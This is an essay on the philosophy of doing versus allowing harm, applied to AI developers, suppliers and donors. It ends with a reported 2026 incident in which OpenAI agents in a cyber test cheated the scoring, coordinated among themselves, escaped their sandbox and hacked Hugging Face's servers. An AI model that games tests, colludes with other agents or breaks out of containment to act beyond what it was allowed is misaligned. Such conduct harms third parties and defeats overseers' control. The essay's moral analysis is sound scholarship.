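# Doing and Allowing Harm in AI Risk: What Developers, Suppliers, Users and Outsiders Owe

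## What does it mean to say that AI developers do harm and others only allow it?

Moral philosophers distinguish doing harm, which means producing it, from allowing harm, which means failing to prevent it. Someone who poisons another person does harm, while someone who withholds an antidote from a snakebite victim allows it. According to the doctrine of doing and allowing, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, other things being equal. Writers on abortion, euthanasia and global poverty have long relied on the doctrine or attacked it. It now bears on artificial intelligence because some of the people who build the most capable AI systems say that such systems could cause a catastrophe.

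A company might train an AI system even though its directors believe it could kill everyone. A rich donor with no tie to the company might buy a second house instead of paying for research that would make those deaths less likely. If the catastrophe comes, both the directors and the donor will have failed to lower the odds of it when they could have. Yet most people would see the company's conduct as different in kind, because the company made the system that killed people, while the donor only failed to help prevent the deaths. It is then easy to conclude that the company had a strict duty not to build the system and the donor had a looser duty to help.

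### The danger, and what developers say about it

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a global scale, up to human extinction. Companies train AI systems on data and feedback, and cannot write out or fully inspect the aims that result. In the scenario that worries people most, a system much more capable than people has aims its makers did not want, resists correction, and pursues those aims at everyone's expense. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies this danger, said in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that superintelligent AI built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". TVW also cites reports of models that violated their instructions during testing and in some cases broke out of containment and hacked real companies. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks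 the fear of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and sees centralized control of AI as the larger danger. The size of the risk is also disputed. Scher, citing a survey of AI researchers, puts it at a median of about 10%.

The heads of two frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) have said publicly that they take the danger seriously. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in a January essay that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (The Irish Times, *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief*, 2026). In the same essay, he listed AI companies themselves among the dangers, just after authoritarian governments (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In September, Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned world leaders that the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control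 it (Compton and Lachter, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, 2026). On 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wrote that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued the aims people gave it, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*).

ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies have to gain from such statements, and some sceptics think that talk of doom could lead to rules that favour large firms over small ones. But both companies claim that their caution has set them back. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI said that its September pause in training and evaluating most of its capable models had hurt its competitive position, and Anthropic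 delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The moral argument uses the statements as evidence of what the developers believe, so they do not have to prove that the danger is real. A company whose chief executive talks this way cannot later claim that it never considered the danger. The statements do not show that anyone at these companies expects the next model to kill everyone, so the company in the opening case is a more extreme version of the real ones.

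### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the thought about the company and the donor runs:

1. Other things equal, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.
2. Building an AI system that may cause a catastrophe is doing harm, or risking doing it.
3. Failing to fund or support the prevention of that catastrophe is only allowing harm.
4. So developers have a strict duty not to build such systems, while outsiders (people, foundations and states that do not build, supply, finance or buy frontier AI) have a weaker duty to help prevent the danger.

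James Rachels argued in *Killing and Starving to Death* that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. If he was right, premise 1 is false and the argument fails. Premise 2 rests on two separate claims, and both need defending. The first is that the developer has done what the AI system does, although the system, not the engineers, would carry out the lethal acts. The second is that exposing everyone to the chance of a catastrophe is already a wrong, even if the catastrophe never comes about. Premise 3 looks true of the donor, but it is less clearly true of chip makers, cloud providers, paying customers, and perhaps a state that could have stopped the work by law.

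Someone can accept all three premises and still resist the conclusion. A developer might reply that the public has consented to the risk, that a competitor would build the same system anyway, or that the stakes are high enough to justify breaking the rule. A critic might argue that the conclusion should be stricter, because nobody may carry on an activity whose victims could never be compensated. Who should pay for safety is a separate question, since a person can owe money towards averting a danger that someone else created.

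### Negative and positive duties

The modern discussion began with the British philosopher Philippa Foot, who borrowed the distinction between negative and positive duties from the law in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). A negative duty is a duty not to harm or interfere with others, for example by killing or robbing them. A positive duty is a duty to help others or protect them from harm, such as parents' duty to look after their children. Foot also counted acts of charity as positive duties, though some of them are not strictly owed. She thought there was surely something wrong with people in rich countries who let others starve abroad, but that it was nonsense to pretend the difference between this and sending them poisoned food is only a legal one.

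Foot later tested the contrast more cleanly in *Killing and Letting Die*, using two rescues. In the first, a party in a jeep is racing to save five people from the incoming tide when it hears of one man in danger elsewhere. The rescuers have no time for both, so they leave him to die, and this seems right. In the second, the one man lies trapped on the only road, safe unless the jeep runs him over. Now the rescuers must stop, though five people will drown. The numbers are the same in both cases, but in the second the rescuers would have to run over a man who was in no danger except from them. The needs of the five outweigh the positive duty to help the one man, but not the negative duty to refrain from harming him.

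Another of her examples is closer to industry. She holds that nobody may knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while making a substance that will save many, even if the poisoning is only a side effect. This case poses a problem for an AI company that hopes to cure diseases with its models, although the models, unlike the fumes, are not certain to kill anyone.

### Four relations to a harmful sequence

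These verdicts rest on an account of what it is to produce a harm. Foot began from the ordinary idea that particular effects result from particular sequences of events, the same idea a coroner relies on to determine what someone died of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* identifies four relations that, on her account, a person's conduct can have to such a sequence. Initiating and sustaining it are ways of doing harm, while enabling it and forbearing to prevent it are ways of allowing harm. In the table below, the everyday cases are Foot's, except for the fire, and the AI cases are provisional.

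| Relation | What the agent does | Everyday case | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating | Starts the harmful sequence | Putting poison in someone's drink | A developer trains and runs a system that escapes its control and kills people |
| Sustaining | Keeps the sequence going when it would otherwise have stopped | Throwing wood on a dying fire that then spreads to a neighbour's barn | An operator restarts a system that had shut down partway through an attack |
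| Enabling | Removes an obstacle that was holding the sequence back | Opening a door so that an animal gets out | A firm strips the safeguards from a model, and a stranger uses it as a weapon |
| Forbearing to prevent | Leaves running a sequence that the agent could have stopped | Watching someone walk into a trap without a warning | A donor leaves safety research without funds |

The entries for enabling are the most open to challenge, and they matter a good deal to anyone who sells chips or publishes open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter). According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Fiona Woollard objects that Foot never explains how to distinguish enabling from sustaining. A cloud company that keeps supplying computing power to a system already doing damage might be doing either. Foot seems at first to have counted only the person who initiates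 a sequence as doing harm. Woollard notes in her survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that Foot later added sustaining, on the ground that whoever keeps a sequence going begins a new stage of it.

The donor's case also raises a difficulty about timing. On a natural reading of Foot, a person allows harm only when some threat is already under way, but the donor's decision not to give comes years before anyone has trained the dangerous system. Warren Quinn, an American philosopher, raised a similar worry with the case of a man who usually refuels his aged neighbour's furnace but one day rushes off to save some friends. The neighbour freezes. The man has allowed the death and not caused it by his own agency, yet the neighbour was hardly in danger before he left. Woollard answers that the timing of the threat doesn't matter. A driver who will not stop for a man trapped on a hillside allows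 his death whether the boulder is already rolling or starts down several hours later. What matters is whether the sequence leading to the harm is suitably independent of what the agent does. Woollard admits that Foot did not explain "suitably" fully enough, but on any plausible reading the donor meets this condition, because he has no part in the company's work.

Foot conceded that some deaths have no single fatal sequence. In her example, which she took from lawyers, a traveller sets out across the desert after one enemy has bored a hole in his water barrel and another has filled it with brine. AI development could produce cases of this kind, because several companies build on one another's methods.

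### Distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one

A person can do harm without intending it. Foot described merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous, and unemployed gravediggers who passed on the same oil to get orders for graves. The gravediggers intended the deaths and the merchants only foresaw them, but the merchants were also murderers, both legally and morally. Someone can also intend a harm that he only allows, as when he lets a child drown in order to inherit the child's fortune. Hardly anyone accuses AI companies of wanting people to die, but the lack of that wish does not mean that they only allow harm rather than do it. Unlike the merchants, who knew their oil would kill people, the companies believe only that their products might.

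Whether someone does harm or merely allows it does not depend on how likely the harm is. A poisoner who adds small doses to her victim's meals kills him if he dies, even if the poison had a 20% chance of failing. If only one person can water a plant and she does not, its death is certain, but she merely allows it. A developer therefore cannot claim to be merely allowing deaths on the ground that they are unlikely. Low odds may make the developer's conduct easier to defend, but not by changing it from doing harm to allowing it.

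The distinction between doing and allowing harm also differs from the distinction between moving and keeping still. Foot points out that an actor who fails to turn up generally spoils the performance and does not just allow it to be spoiled. In a case from Jonathan Bennett, a benefactor telephones her attorney to cancel a regular payment and so lets a starving child die. She acts, but arguably only allows the death. Philosophers dispute both classifications. If both are correct, sitting back while an AI agent does damage does not by itself make the laboratory that started it a bystander, and signing a letter that ends a safety grant does not by itself make a foundation a doer of harm.

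Finally, a developer that does harm needs a particular kind of justification, but it may have one, so doing harm is not always wrong. People who kill in self-defence are often justified, while parents who fail to feed their children only allow harm and still do something appalling. If "doing harm" already meant "acting wrongly", premise 1 would be true by definition and premise 2 would assume the argument's conclusion.

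### Justification and blame

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended the doctrine as a claim about rights. In his view, it concerns how much it takes to justify an act, not how bad the act is when nothing justifies it. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is a person's right that others stay out of her home. The police can override that right more easily than ordinary citizens can, but when they break in without justification, their conduct is if anything worse than a burglar's. Quinn thought blame depends far more on motive and expected harm than on how easily the right can be overridden.

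The same holds for the company and the donor. Suppose the donor withholds the money because he wants humanity to end. He has only allowed harm, but few people would think better of him than of an engineer who took a reckless risk in the hope of curing cancer. We can use Premises 1 to 3 to work out what sort of excuse each could offer, but not to rank the two people.

A duty is weaker, in this sense, if a smaller sacrifice or a lesser competing good is enough to override it. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, the second part of Woollard's survey, gives an example. You may let Bob drown if jumping into the river to save him would kill you, but you may not push him in to save your own life. Your life is at stake both times, and that excuses only allowing the harm. Similarly, a developer cannot defend a lethal system on the grounds that the company would go bankrupt without it, whereas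 a donor may decline to bankrupt himself for safety research.

But the donor's duty can still be demanding. Foot held that people often have a strict duty to prevent harm to others, and that refusing to help can be a gross failure of charity even where no strict duty exists. A parent who starves a child may be guilty of murder, although the duty to feed the child is a positive duty. The doctrine gives outsiders a wider range of acceptable excuses for not helping, but each excuse must point to a real sacrifice. Going without a second house is a small sacrifice if it lowers the chance that everyone dies.

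## Is doing harm really harder to justify than allowing it?

James Rachels's best-known attack on premise 1 compares two deaths in a bathtub. In his wording, quoted in *The withholding/withdrawing distinction in the end-of-life debate*, Smith stands to gain a large inheritance if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same plan, but he finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels expects us to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. Because he thinks the cases differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die, he concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. On his view, if most real killings are worse than most real failures to save, other factors such as motive must explain the difference.

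Rachels calls the general claim the Equivalence Thesis. It implies that our duty to give aid is much stronger than most people assume, though not that every failure to save is as bad as every murder. The thesis would therefore do little to excuse an AI company. It would mainly affect the donor, who could no longer defend himself by saying that he had only failed to help.

### What the bathtub cases prove

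Philosophers have attacked the argument at each step, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the main replies. Scott Hill denies that the cases differ only in the way Rachels says. Jones could either kill his cousin or let him die, whereas Smith never had the option of merely letting him die. Hill therefore adds a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. A defender of Rachels could answer that the third man seems worse only because he goes out of his way to kill, which reflects on his character.

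Frances Kamm doubts that Smith and Jones are morally equal. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if doing so would bring the child back to life. If she is right, Smith has made himself liable to a loss that Jones has not, even though many people find both men equally repulsive.

Shelly Kagan accepts the verdict on the two cases for the sake of argument but attacks what Rachels infers from it. The inference depends on what Kagan calls the Additive Assumption, which treats the moral status of an act as the sum of the contributions of each factor. On that assumption, killing adds the same amount of wrongness in every pair of otherwise identical cases, so a single pair in which it adds nothing shows that the amount is zero. But Kagan asks why the factors should add up and not, say, multiply. If they multiply, the same factor can make a large difference in one case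 and none in another.

Kagan also points out that the same method can equally support the opposite conclusion. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard 2013) describes a suitable pair of cases. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital at once. In the first case, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. In the second, the boulder blocks Bob's road, and he can get past only by pushing it down the slope onto Victor. Most people think Bob may drive on in the first case but may not push the boulder in the second. These cases suggest that killing is worse than letting die, while the bathtub cases suggest that it is no worse, so one pair of cases can't settle the question.

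The boulder cases are also closer to what premise 1 is about, because Bob has a serious excuse and we must judge whether it is good enough. Smith and Jones have no excuse, so their cases cannot show whether killing needs a better excuse than letting die does. Quinn made this reply to Rachels, and it follows from his view that the doctrine concerns whether acts are justified, not how bad unjustified acts are. Räsänen and Häyry (2024), in *Fifty Years of Killing and Letting Die*, make the related complaint that Rachels, in using the Smith and Jones cases to defend euthanasia, takes a reaction to a case in which letting die is clearly wrong and applies it to cases in which letting die is permissible.

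### A person's say over her own body

The doctrine still needs a defence of its own, and Quinn's begins with the man trapped on the road in Foot's rescue case. Suppose that morality drew no line between killing him and letting others die. The rescuers could then run him over if the people they are trying to save stood to gain more than he stood to lose, and would have to spare him if not. His objection would make no difference either way, so he would have no real say over whether other people destroy his body. Quinn holds that something is morally a person's own only if his say over it can override the greater needs of others. Without that authority, the man's body "seems rather to belong to the human community". Quinn also argues that we cannot coherently give positive rights precedence over negative ones, and concludes that negative rights must come first.

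Frances Howard-Snyder objects that Quinn's argument would support almost any set of special protections. We could divide rights into those of children and those of adults, or into rights over the upper half of the body and rights over the lower half, and give one group precedence. Under either division, people would still have some say that did not depend on adding up everyone's interests. Those divisions are arbitrary, but Quinn has not explained why his own is better.

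Woollard tries to supply what is missing, starting with an analysis of the distinction. In her analysis, a person does harm if some fact about his behaviour is part of the sequence leading to it, and merely allows harm if the relevant facts about his behaviour are only background conditions. Bob's push is part of the sequence that kills Victor. The fact that Bob did not put his car in the way is a background condition, like the fact that there was no wall on the hillside.

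She then describes two ways in which one person can intrude on another. In causal imposition, a sequence runs from someone's behaviour to an effect on another person's body or belongings. In normative imposition, someone has a duty to use her own body or belongings for another person's sake. The argument then runs:

1. If something belongs to a person, her needs and wishes count for more than other people's in deciding what may happen to it.
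2. She does not have this status if others may damage or use the thing whenever they need to, so she needs protection from causal imposition.
3. Nor does she have it if she must hand the thing over whenever someone else could make better use of it, so she needs protection from normative imposition.
4. Doing harm imposes causally on the victim, while a duty to prevent harm imposes normatively on the person who has the duty.
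5. So if anything belongs to us, doing harm must be harder to justify than allowing it.

Owning a car illustrates the two protections. A car is not really mine if other people may take it apart when they need the parts, or if I have to check whether anyone needs it more before I drive to work. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (Blair 2015) quotes the second example from Woollard's later book.

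This is also Woollard's answer to Howard-Snyder. The line between doing and allowing marks where one person's conduct or needs enter another person's sphere, whereas a line between the upper and lower halves of the body has nothing to do with what makes a body someone's own. A critic might ask why we should not protect bodies from all harm, whether others do it or allow it. Woollard replies that my authority would then extend to everyone else's body, because they would have to use theirs to keep mine safe. None of us would be free to use our bodies for our own ends.

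The conclusion is conditional, as Woollard says, but someone who rejects it has to claim that not even our bodies belong to us. The protections are also limited. My car can still be mine even if I have to use it to drive a man with a heart attack to hospital, and even if doing so seriously damages it. Woollard thinks our authority over our bodies is much more important than our authority over other things. This matters for the AI argument because a catastrophe would destroy people's bodies, whereas a duty to fund safety research would demand only the donor's money. Her argument therefore gives the public strong protection against the developer, but gives the donor weaker protection against the public.

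Blair finds the moral half of Woollard's defence convincing but doubts that her analysis always classifies cases correctly as doing or allowing. In one of his counterexamples, someone pushes an occupied car down a slope. The car sets off a landslide, the landslide sweeps away a rock that would have stopped the car, and the car goes over a cliff. The death depends on the absence of the rock, which looks like a background condition, so the analysis seems to imply that the pusher merely allowed the death. Woollard answers that the death would still have depended on the push if someone else had moved the rock. Blair is not satisfied and argues that a stabbing raises the same problem, since the victim dies through a lack of blood to the brain. These cases are objections to how Woollard distinguishes doing from allowing, and they don't settle whether the distinction matters morally when it is drawn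 properly.

### Responsible agency

Samuel Scheffler defends the doctrine without relying on claims about bodies or on any particular account of the distinction between doing and allowing. He argues that a person who holds herself to a moral requirement sees herself as having reasons to act in one way rather than another, and as having the job of regulating her conduct by those reasons. Regulating her conduct is something she does, not something she merely lets happen. So anyone who accepts moral requirements at all already takes a special responsibility for what she does.

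This doesn't yet show that the requirements themselves should treat doing and allowing differently. A person could take special responsibility for her conduct and still hold that her only duty was to bring about the best outcome. Scheffler thinks this combination is unstable. Such a morality would treat everyone's agency only as a means to good results. But when we hold people responsible, we also think that wrongdoers deserve blame, whether or not blaming them would do any good. We therefore already recognise reasons that are not instrumental, and Scheffler argues that our moral requirements have to reflect them.

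The argument explains why an engineer might care especially about what she herself builds, even if her effect on the world's total risk is small. Whether it supports the distinction between doing and allowing harm in particular is less clear. Scheffler says only that our practices require some distinction of this kind, and one between intended and merely foreseen harm might serve as well. The argument also doesn't show how much harder doing harm should be to justify.

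### Is it only a matter of cost?

Jonathan Bennett thought that we would stop believing the distinction between doing and allowing matters once we stated it clearly. He defined it by considering all the ways a person could have moved at the time. If most of them would not have led to the harm, her connection to it is positive, which is roughly what we mean by doing. If most of them would have led to it, her connection is negative, which is roughly allowing. Someone who pours salt on a slug is positively connected to its death, because almost any other movement would have left it alive. Someone who fails to move a slug out of the path of a car is negatively connected to its death, because only a few of the movements open to her would have saved it.

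It is hard to see why the number of alternatives should make a moral difference. Bennett says it doesn't, and offers another explanation of why killing usually seems worse. Avoiding a harm is usually easy when most of the things a person could do would avoid it, but often takes more effort or sacrifice when only a few would. It is worse to be responsible for a harm one could easily have avoided, and we mistake this difference in effort or sacrifice for a difference between doing and allowing. On Bennett's view, doing harm and allowing it are equally wrong when avoiding them would take the same effort and sacrifice.

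Quinn replied with two cases in which a man named Henry must choose whether to move. In the first, if Henry keeps still, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off a bomb that kills Bill, but any movement will prevent this. In the second, any movement will trip a motion detector and set off the bomb, but keeping still will prevent this. Bennett's analysis implies that Henry is positively connected to the death if he lies still in the dust case, and negatively connected if he waves an arm in front of the detector. Most people would say the reverse. They would also say that Henry may keep still in the dust case if he must do so to save five others, but that he may not trip the detector to save five.

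Bennett's partial answer is that keeping still is so rarely the only way to bring about a harm that we assume too quickly that a motionless person merely allows things to happen. He imagines someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest and suffocates her by staying there, which does look like killing. But this answer does not explain the detector case, where waving an arm plainly kills Bill. Howard-Snyder's story of an assassin with a second gunman behind him raises a similar problem for the analysis. Woollard, who makes some use of Bennett's idea, also thinks the number of alternatives matters morally. A duty to do one of a few specific things with my body puts it at someone else's service, while a duty to avoid a few specific things leaves me free to do almost anything else.

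If Bennett is right, premise 1 is false, but part of the argument about AI still holds. Training a dangerous system takes a great deal of deliberate work, and a company's staff could avoid producing it by doing almost anything else with their time. The company can avoid its part in the harm without discovering anything or rescuing anyone, though OpenAI's complaint that a pause weakened its competitive position suggests that holding back can hurt a company's business. Even losing the company would be a small loss compared with the chance of a global catastrophe. So Bennett could still condemn a developer that believed its system might kill everyone and built it to stay in business.

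Bennett could not condemn building dangerous AI in quite the same way, however. If only sacrifices and outcomes matter, the developer can weigh the diseases it hopes to cure against the deaths it risks, and Foot's rule against making a useful medicine when doing so releases deadly fumes no longer rules this out. The donor also loses most of his advantage. Suppose a small company would go bankrupt if it stopped, while a billionaire could pay for years of safety research without noticing the expense. If each could lower the risk by the same amount, the billionaire would have the weaker excuse. Bennett's view therefore leaves strong reasons not to build dangerous AI, but it no longer supports generally stricter duties for those who build it than for everyone else.

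### What experiments have found

Many of these arguments rely on reactions to invented cases, and psychologists have studied how far such reactions can be trusted. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a disease will kill 600 people unless someone acts. One group of participants chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% preferred the certain option. Another group chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group preferred the certain option. Such framing effects are common in moral judgement. McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found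 an average effect of half a standard deviation in studies that gave different people different wordings. They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results.

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people mind a loss more than missing an equal gain. Some critics of the doctrine suspect that it comes from the same habit, since a murder victim seems to lose a life while a person nobody rescues seems only to miss being saved. Kamm answers with a case in which everyone faces a loss. You are driving five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of poisonous snakes reaches town, and one healthy person is blocking the road. The five will lose their lives if you stop, and the one will lose his if you don't. It still seems wrong to run him over, and the preference for avoiding losses cannot explain why.

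Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, tested doing and allowing more directly by asking people to compare harmful acts with harmful omissions that had the same motives and results. In one story, John is about to play a tennis final against a stronger opponent, Ivan, who is allergic to cayenne pepper. John either recommends a salad dressing that contains cayenne or says nothing when Ivan orders that dressing himself. Participants often rated the omission as less immoral, a pattern psychologists call omission bias. Those who did so tended to say that omissions do not cause outcomes.

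The result has held up so far. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the experiment with 313 Americans recruited online, following a plan registered in advance. Each person read only one version of a story, whereas the original participants compared both. Those who read about an action rated the conduct more immoral than those who read about an omission did, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in a story about a woman who witnesses a car accident. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average reader of the action version judged the conduct more harshly than about two-thirds of those who read the omission version. FORRT, an open-science project that tracks replications, lists this as the only replication of the 1991 study and classes it as successful. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay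 and Feldman, 2021) pooled 21 samples and found a similar average effect of 0.45, but with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.14 to 0.77) and some indication of publication bias.

The stories in the replication are not perfectly matched, though. Ellen either lies to the police about who caused the accident or tells them nothing, so when she acts, she lies as well as causing harm. Participants also thought that people who acted intended the harm more than people who kept quiet, by 0.28 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.58 in Ellen's. Some of the difference in moral ratings may therefore reflect assumptions about intent. Comparing a poisoner with someone who withholds the antidote gives a cleaner contrast. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The Omission Strategy*, cite earlier work in which participants judged the poisoner more harshly even when the experimenters had carefully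 controlled intentions and outcomes.

Cushman and Young (2011) found that whether someone acts or omits to act affects moral judgement mainly by affecting how far people see that person as the cause of the harm. This is roughly what Foot's account would predict, since on her view the doer of harm is the person who produces it. But moral judgement also affects whether people describe someone as doing or allowing harm. In a 2008 experiment by Cushman and colleagues, participants read about a doctor who disconnects a patient from a life-support machine. They were more likely to say that the doctor "ended" the patient's life when he acted out of contempt for the patient, and more likely to say that he "allowed" it to end when he wanted the patient to die with dignity.

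### What the experiments can show

None of these findings shows that the doctrine is true or false. The experimenters showed only that people judge harmful actions more harshly than omissions with the same outcome, as someone who accepts the doctrine would expect. The name "omission bias" suggests that this difference is a mistake, which the experiments didn't show. The ratings also measure how immoral people find conduct that has no good excuse. On Quinn's view, the doctrine has little bearing on such conduct, so an experiment on the doctrine would need to vary the excuse. Experimenters could ask, for example, how many lives John would have to save to justify making Ivan ill, and how many to justify letting Ivan make himself ill.

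The experiments give reason to distrust our reaction to a single vivid case, especially when a change of wording might reverse it. They count less against Quinn's and Woollard's arguments, which also appeal to what it means for a body to be someone's own. The 2008 finding is the most troubling for arguments about AI, because people who already disapprove of AI companies may be quicker to say that the companies "did" whatever their systems do, and may then cite this as the reason for their disapproval. Cushman and colleagues did not think their result posed a special problem for the doctrine, because moral judgement also influences how people apply other concepts, including causation and intention. But the result means that premise 2 needs an argument that would persuade someone with no prior view of the companies.

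Camilla Colombo reasonably treats the distinction as a useful rule of thumb for finding the people who are especially responsible for a harm. She thinks it is reliable in standard cases but less so in cases that are unusual or described in too little detail. A poisoning is a standard case, but a catastrophe that an AI system causes against its makers' wishes is unusual, and nobody can yet describe one in much detail.

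## If an AI system causes the harm, has its developer done it?

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, but in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, against the company's wishes, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. It ran both as agents, programs that take many steps towards a goal on their own, in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. It also switched off some of the usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

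The agents got out, and by 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its live systems, seen some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they got into the systems of a Modal Labs customer and the account of someone who used another service.

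Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an investigation by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, and a contractor for Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages on an improvised board, and around 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* in Business Standard. At first the agents were only trying to cheat the test's automatic scoring. A few tasks were so hard that the test's designers suspected they were impossible, and the agents seem to have cheated because they thought so too, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Many agents remarked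 that the attack was outside their test but joined it anyway, according to Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*.

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. By 5 July the company had discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. It shut the service down, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and restarted cyber testing on 7 July. The incident response leaders did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why that mattered. On 8 July, agents were on the internet again. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face on 20 July.

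This chronology comes mainly from OpenAI. The company limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the records. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

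### Acting through a machine

Woollard holds that someone does harm only if an unbroken chain of what she calls substantial facts connects them to it. A fact is substantial if it is positive, meaning that something is the case rather than absent, or if it goes against what everyone takes for granted. The chain in July looks unbroken, since OpenAI trained the models and started the test, and the agents escaped and entered the servers. Nothing in it resembles Bob's failure to put the car in the boulder's way. If such a chain is enough, OpenAI initiated the harm and therefore did it.

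In *The New Trolley Problem* (2023), Woollard was more cautious about whether her analysis carries over to driverless cars. In an ordinary case, a person's movement or stillness leads to the result, but here a machine determines whether the car swerves. Constraints against doing harm protect us from other agents, not from natural events such as lightning, which don't violate anyone's rights. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves think autonomous machines are closer to natural disasters than to people, because acting for a reason requires consciousness and machines lack it.

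That alone would not clear a developer. Bob's boulder isn't an agent either, and he still kills Victor with it. But unlike a boulder, which goes where someone pushes it, an AI agent picks its own route and may pick one its developer tried to block. The hard question is whether what the AI agent does counts as something its developer does.

Quinn described a man on a train that is carrying him to rescue five people. He sees someone on the track and could pull the cord to stop the train, but he lets it run on for the sake of the five. Quinn counts this as doing harm, even though the man never moves, because he controls the train and wants it to continue. Woollard thinks that control and intention are neither enough nor necessary for doing harm. Someone who sees a log rolling towards his enemy, and leaves it because he wants the enemy hurt, only allows the injury, even if he could easily have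 blocked the log. And a driver who is too frightened to swerve when his car skids towards a pedestrian does harm, although he never wanted the car to go that way. We identify him with the car and treat it as an extension of his body. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack anyone, but the frightened driver's case shows that it may still have done the harm.

Nobody has quite the same relation to a driverless car as a driver has to an ordinary one. Woollard concludes that our present concepts may not determine who does the harm when a driverless car crashes, and that we may need conventions to decide it. We could treat some designer, owner or user as doing what the car does, or treat the car itself as an agent bound by the constraint against doing harm, even if it isn't really an agent. The best choice depends partly on which machines people build and what responsibilities their makers must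 accept before the cars are allowed on the road. Woollard thinks a constraint that rests partly on convention is still binding, as it already is for ordinary drivers.

In *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, Woollard rules out the answer that no constraint applies just because a machine is driving. In her example, a self-driving car is taking a passenger to hospital when it comes to a pedestrian trapped in a narrow road. The passenger will die if the car stops, and the pedestrian will die if it doesn't. Surely the car should stop, and the simplest explanation is that driving on would be doing harm.

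The law is also unsettled on whether OpenAI's agents count as entities in their own right or as an extension of the company, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). On the moral question, Sven Nyholm, whose work Woollard discusses, thinks that if people can still adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, we should see it as a supervised subordinate and hold people responsible as we do in other hierarchies. OpenAI had these powers, though for several days nobody there knew that it needed to use them. A critic might argue that the agents had stopped being subordinates by then, but if that excused the company, developers would be responsible for less of what their systems did when they controlled them badly. Hugging Face's claim to be left alone also didn't depend on how well OpenAI was watching its agents.

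Woollard also argues that the permission to allow harm doesn't apply straightforwardly to machines. A person may refuse a dangerous rescue because they have a claim to their own body, but an empty driverless car has no such claim, and its programmers have to decide how it will react anyway. Requiring them to make the car reduce deaths where it can therefore need not be too demanding. AI companies likewise have to settle, deliberately or by default, what an agent does when it meets an impossible task. Making it stop and report the problem is not optional for the company in the way that a dangerous rescue is optional for a person.

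### Is delegating a third category?

Linda Eggert (2023), in *Autonomised harming*, suggests that doing and allowing may not cover every case. She discusses self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, where an algorithm decides whether and whom to harm. She starts from the common view that someone violates a right only by breaching a duty. These machines act with some independence but have no duties. If one of them kills a person and no human has breached a duty, it is hard to say that anyone violated the victim's right to life.

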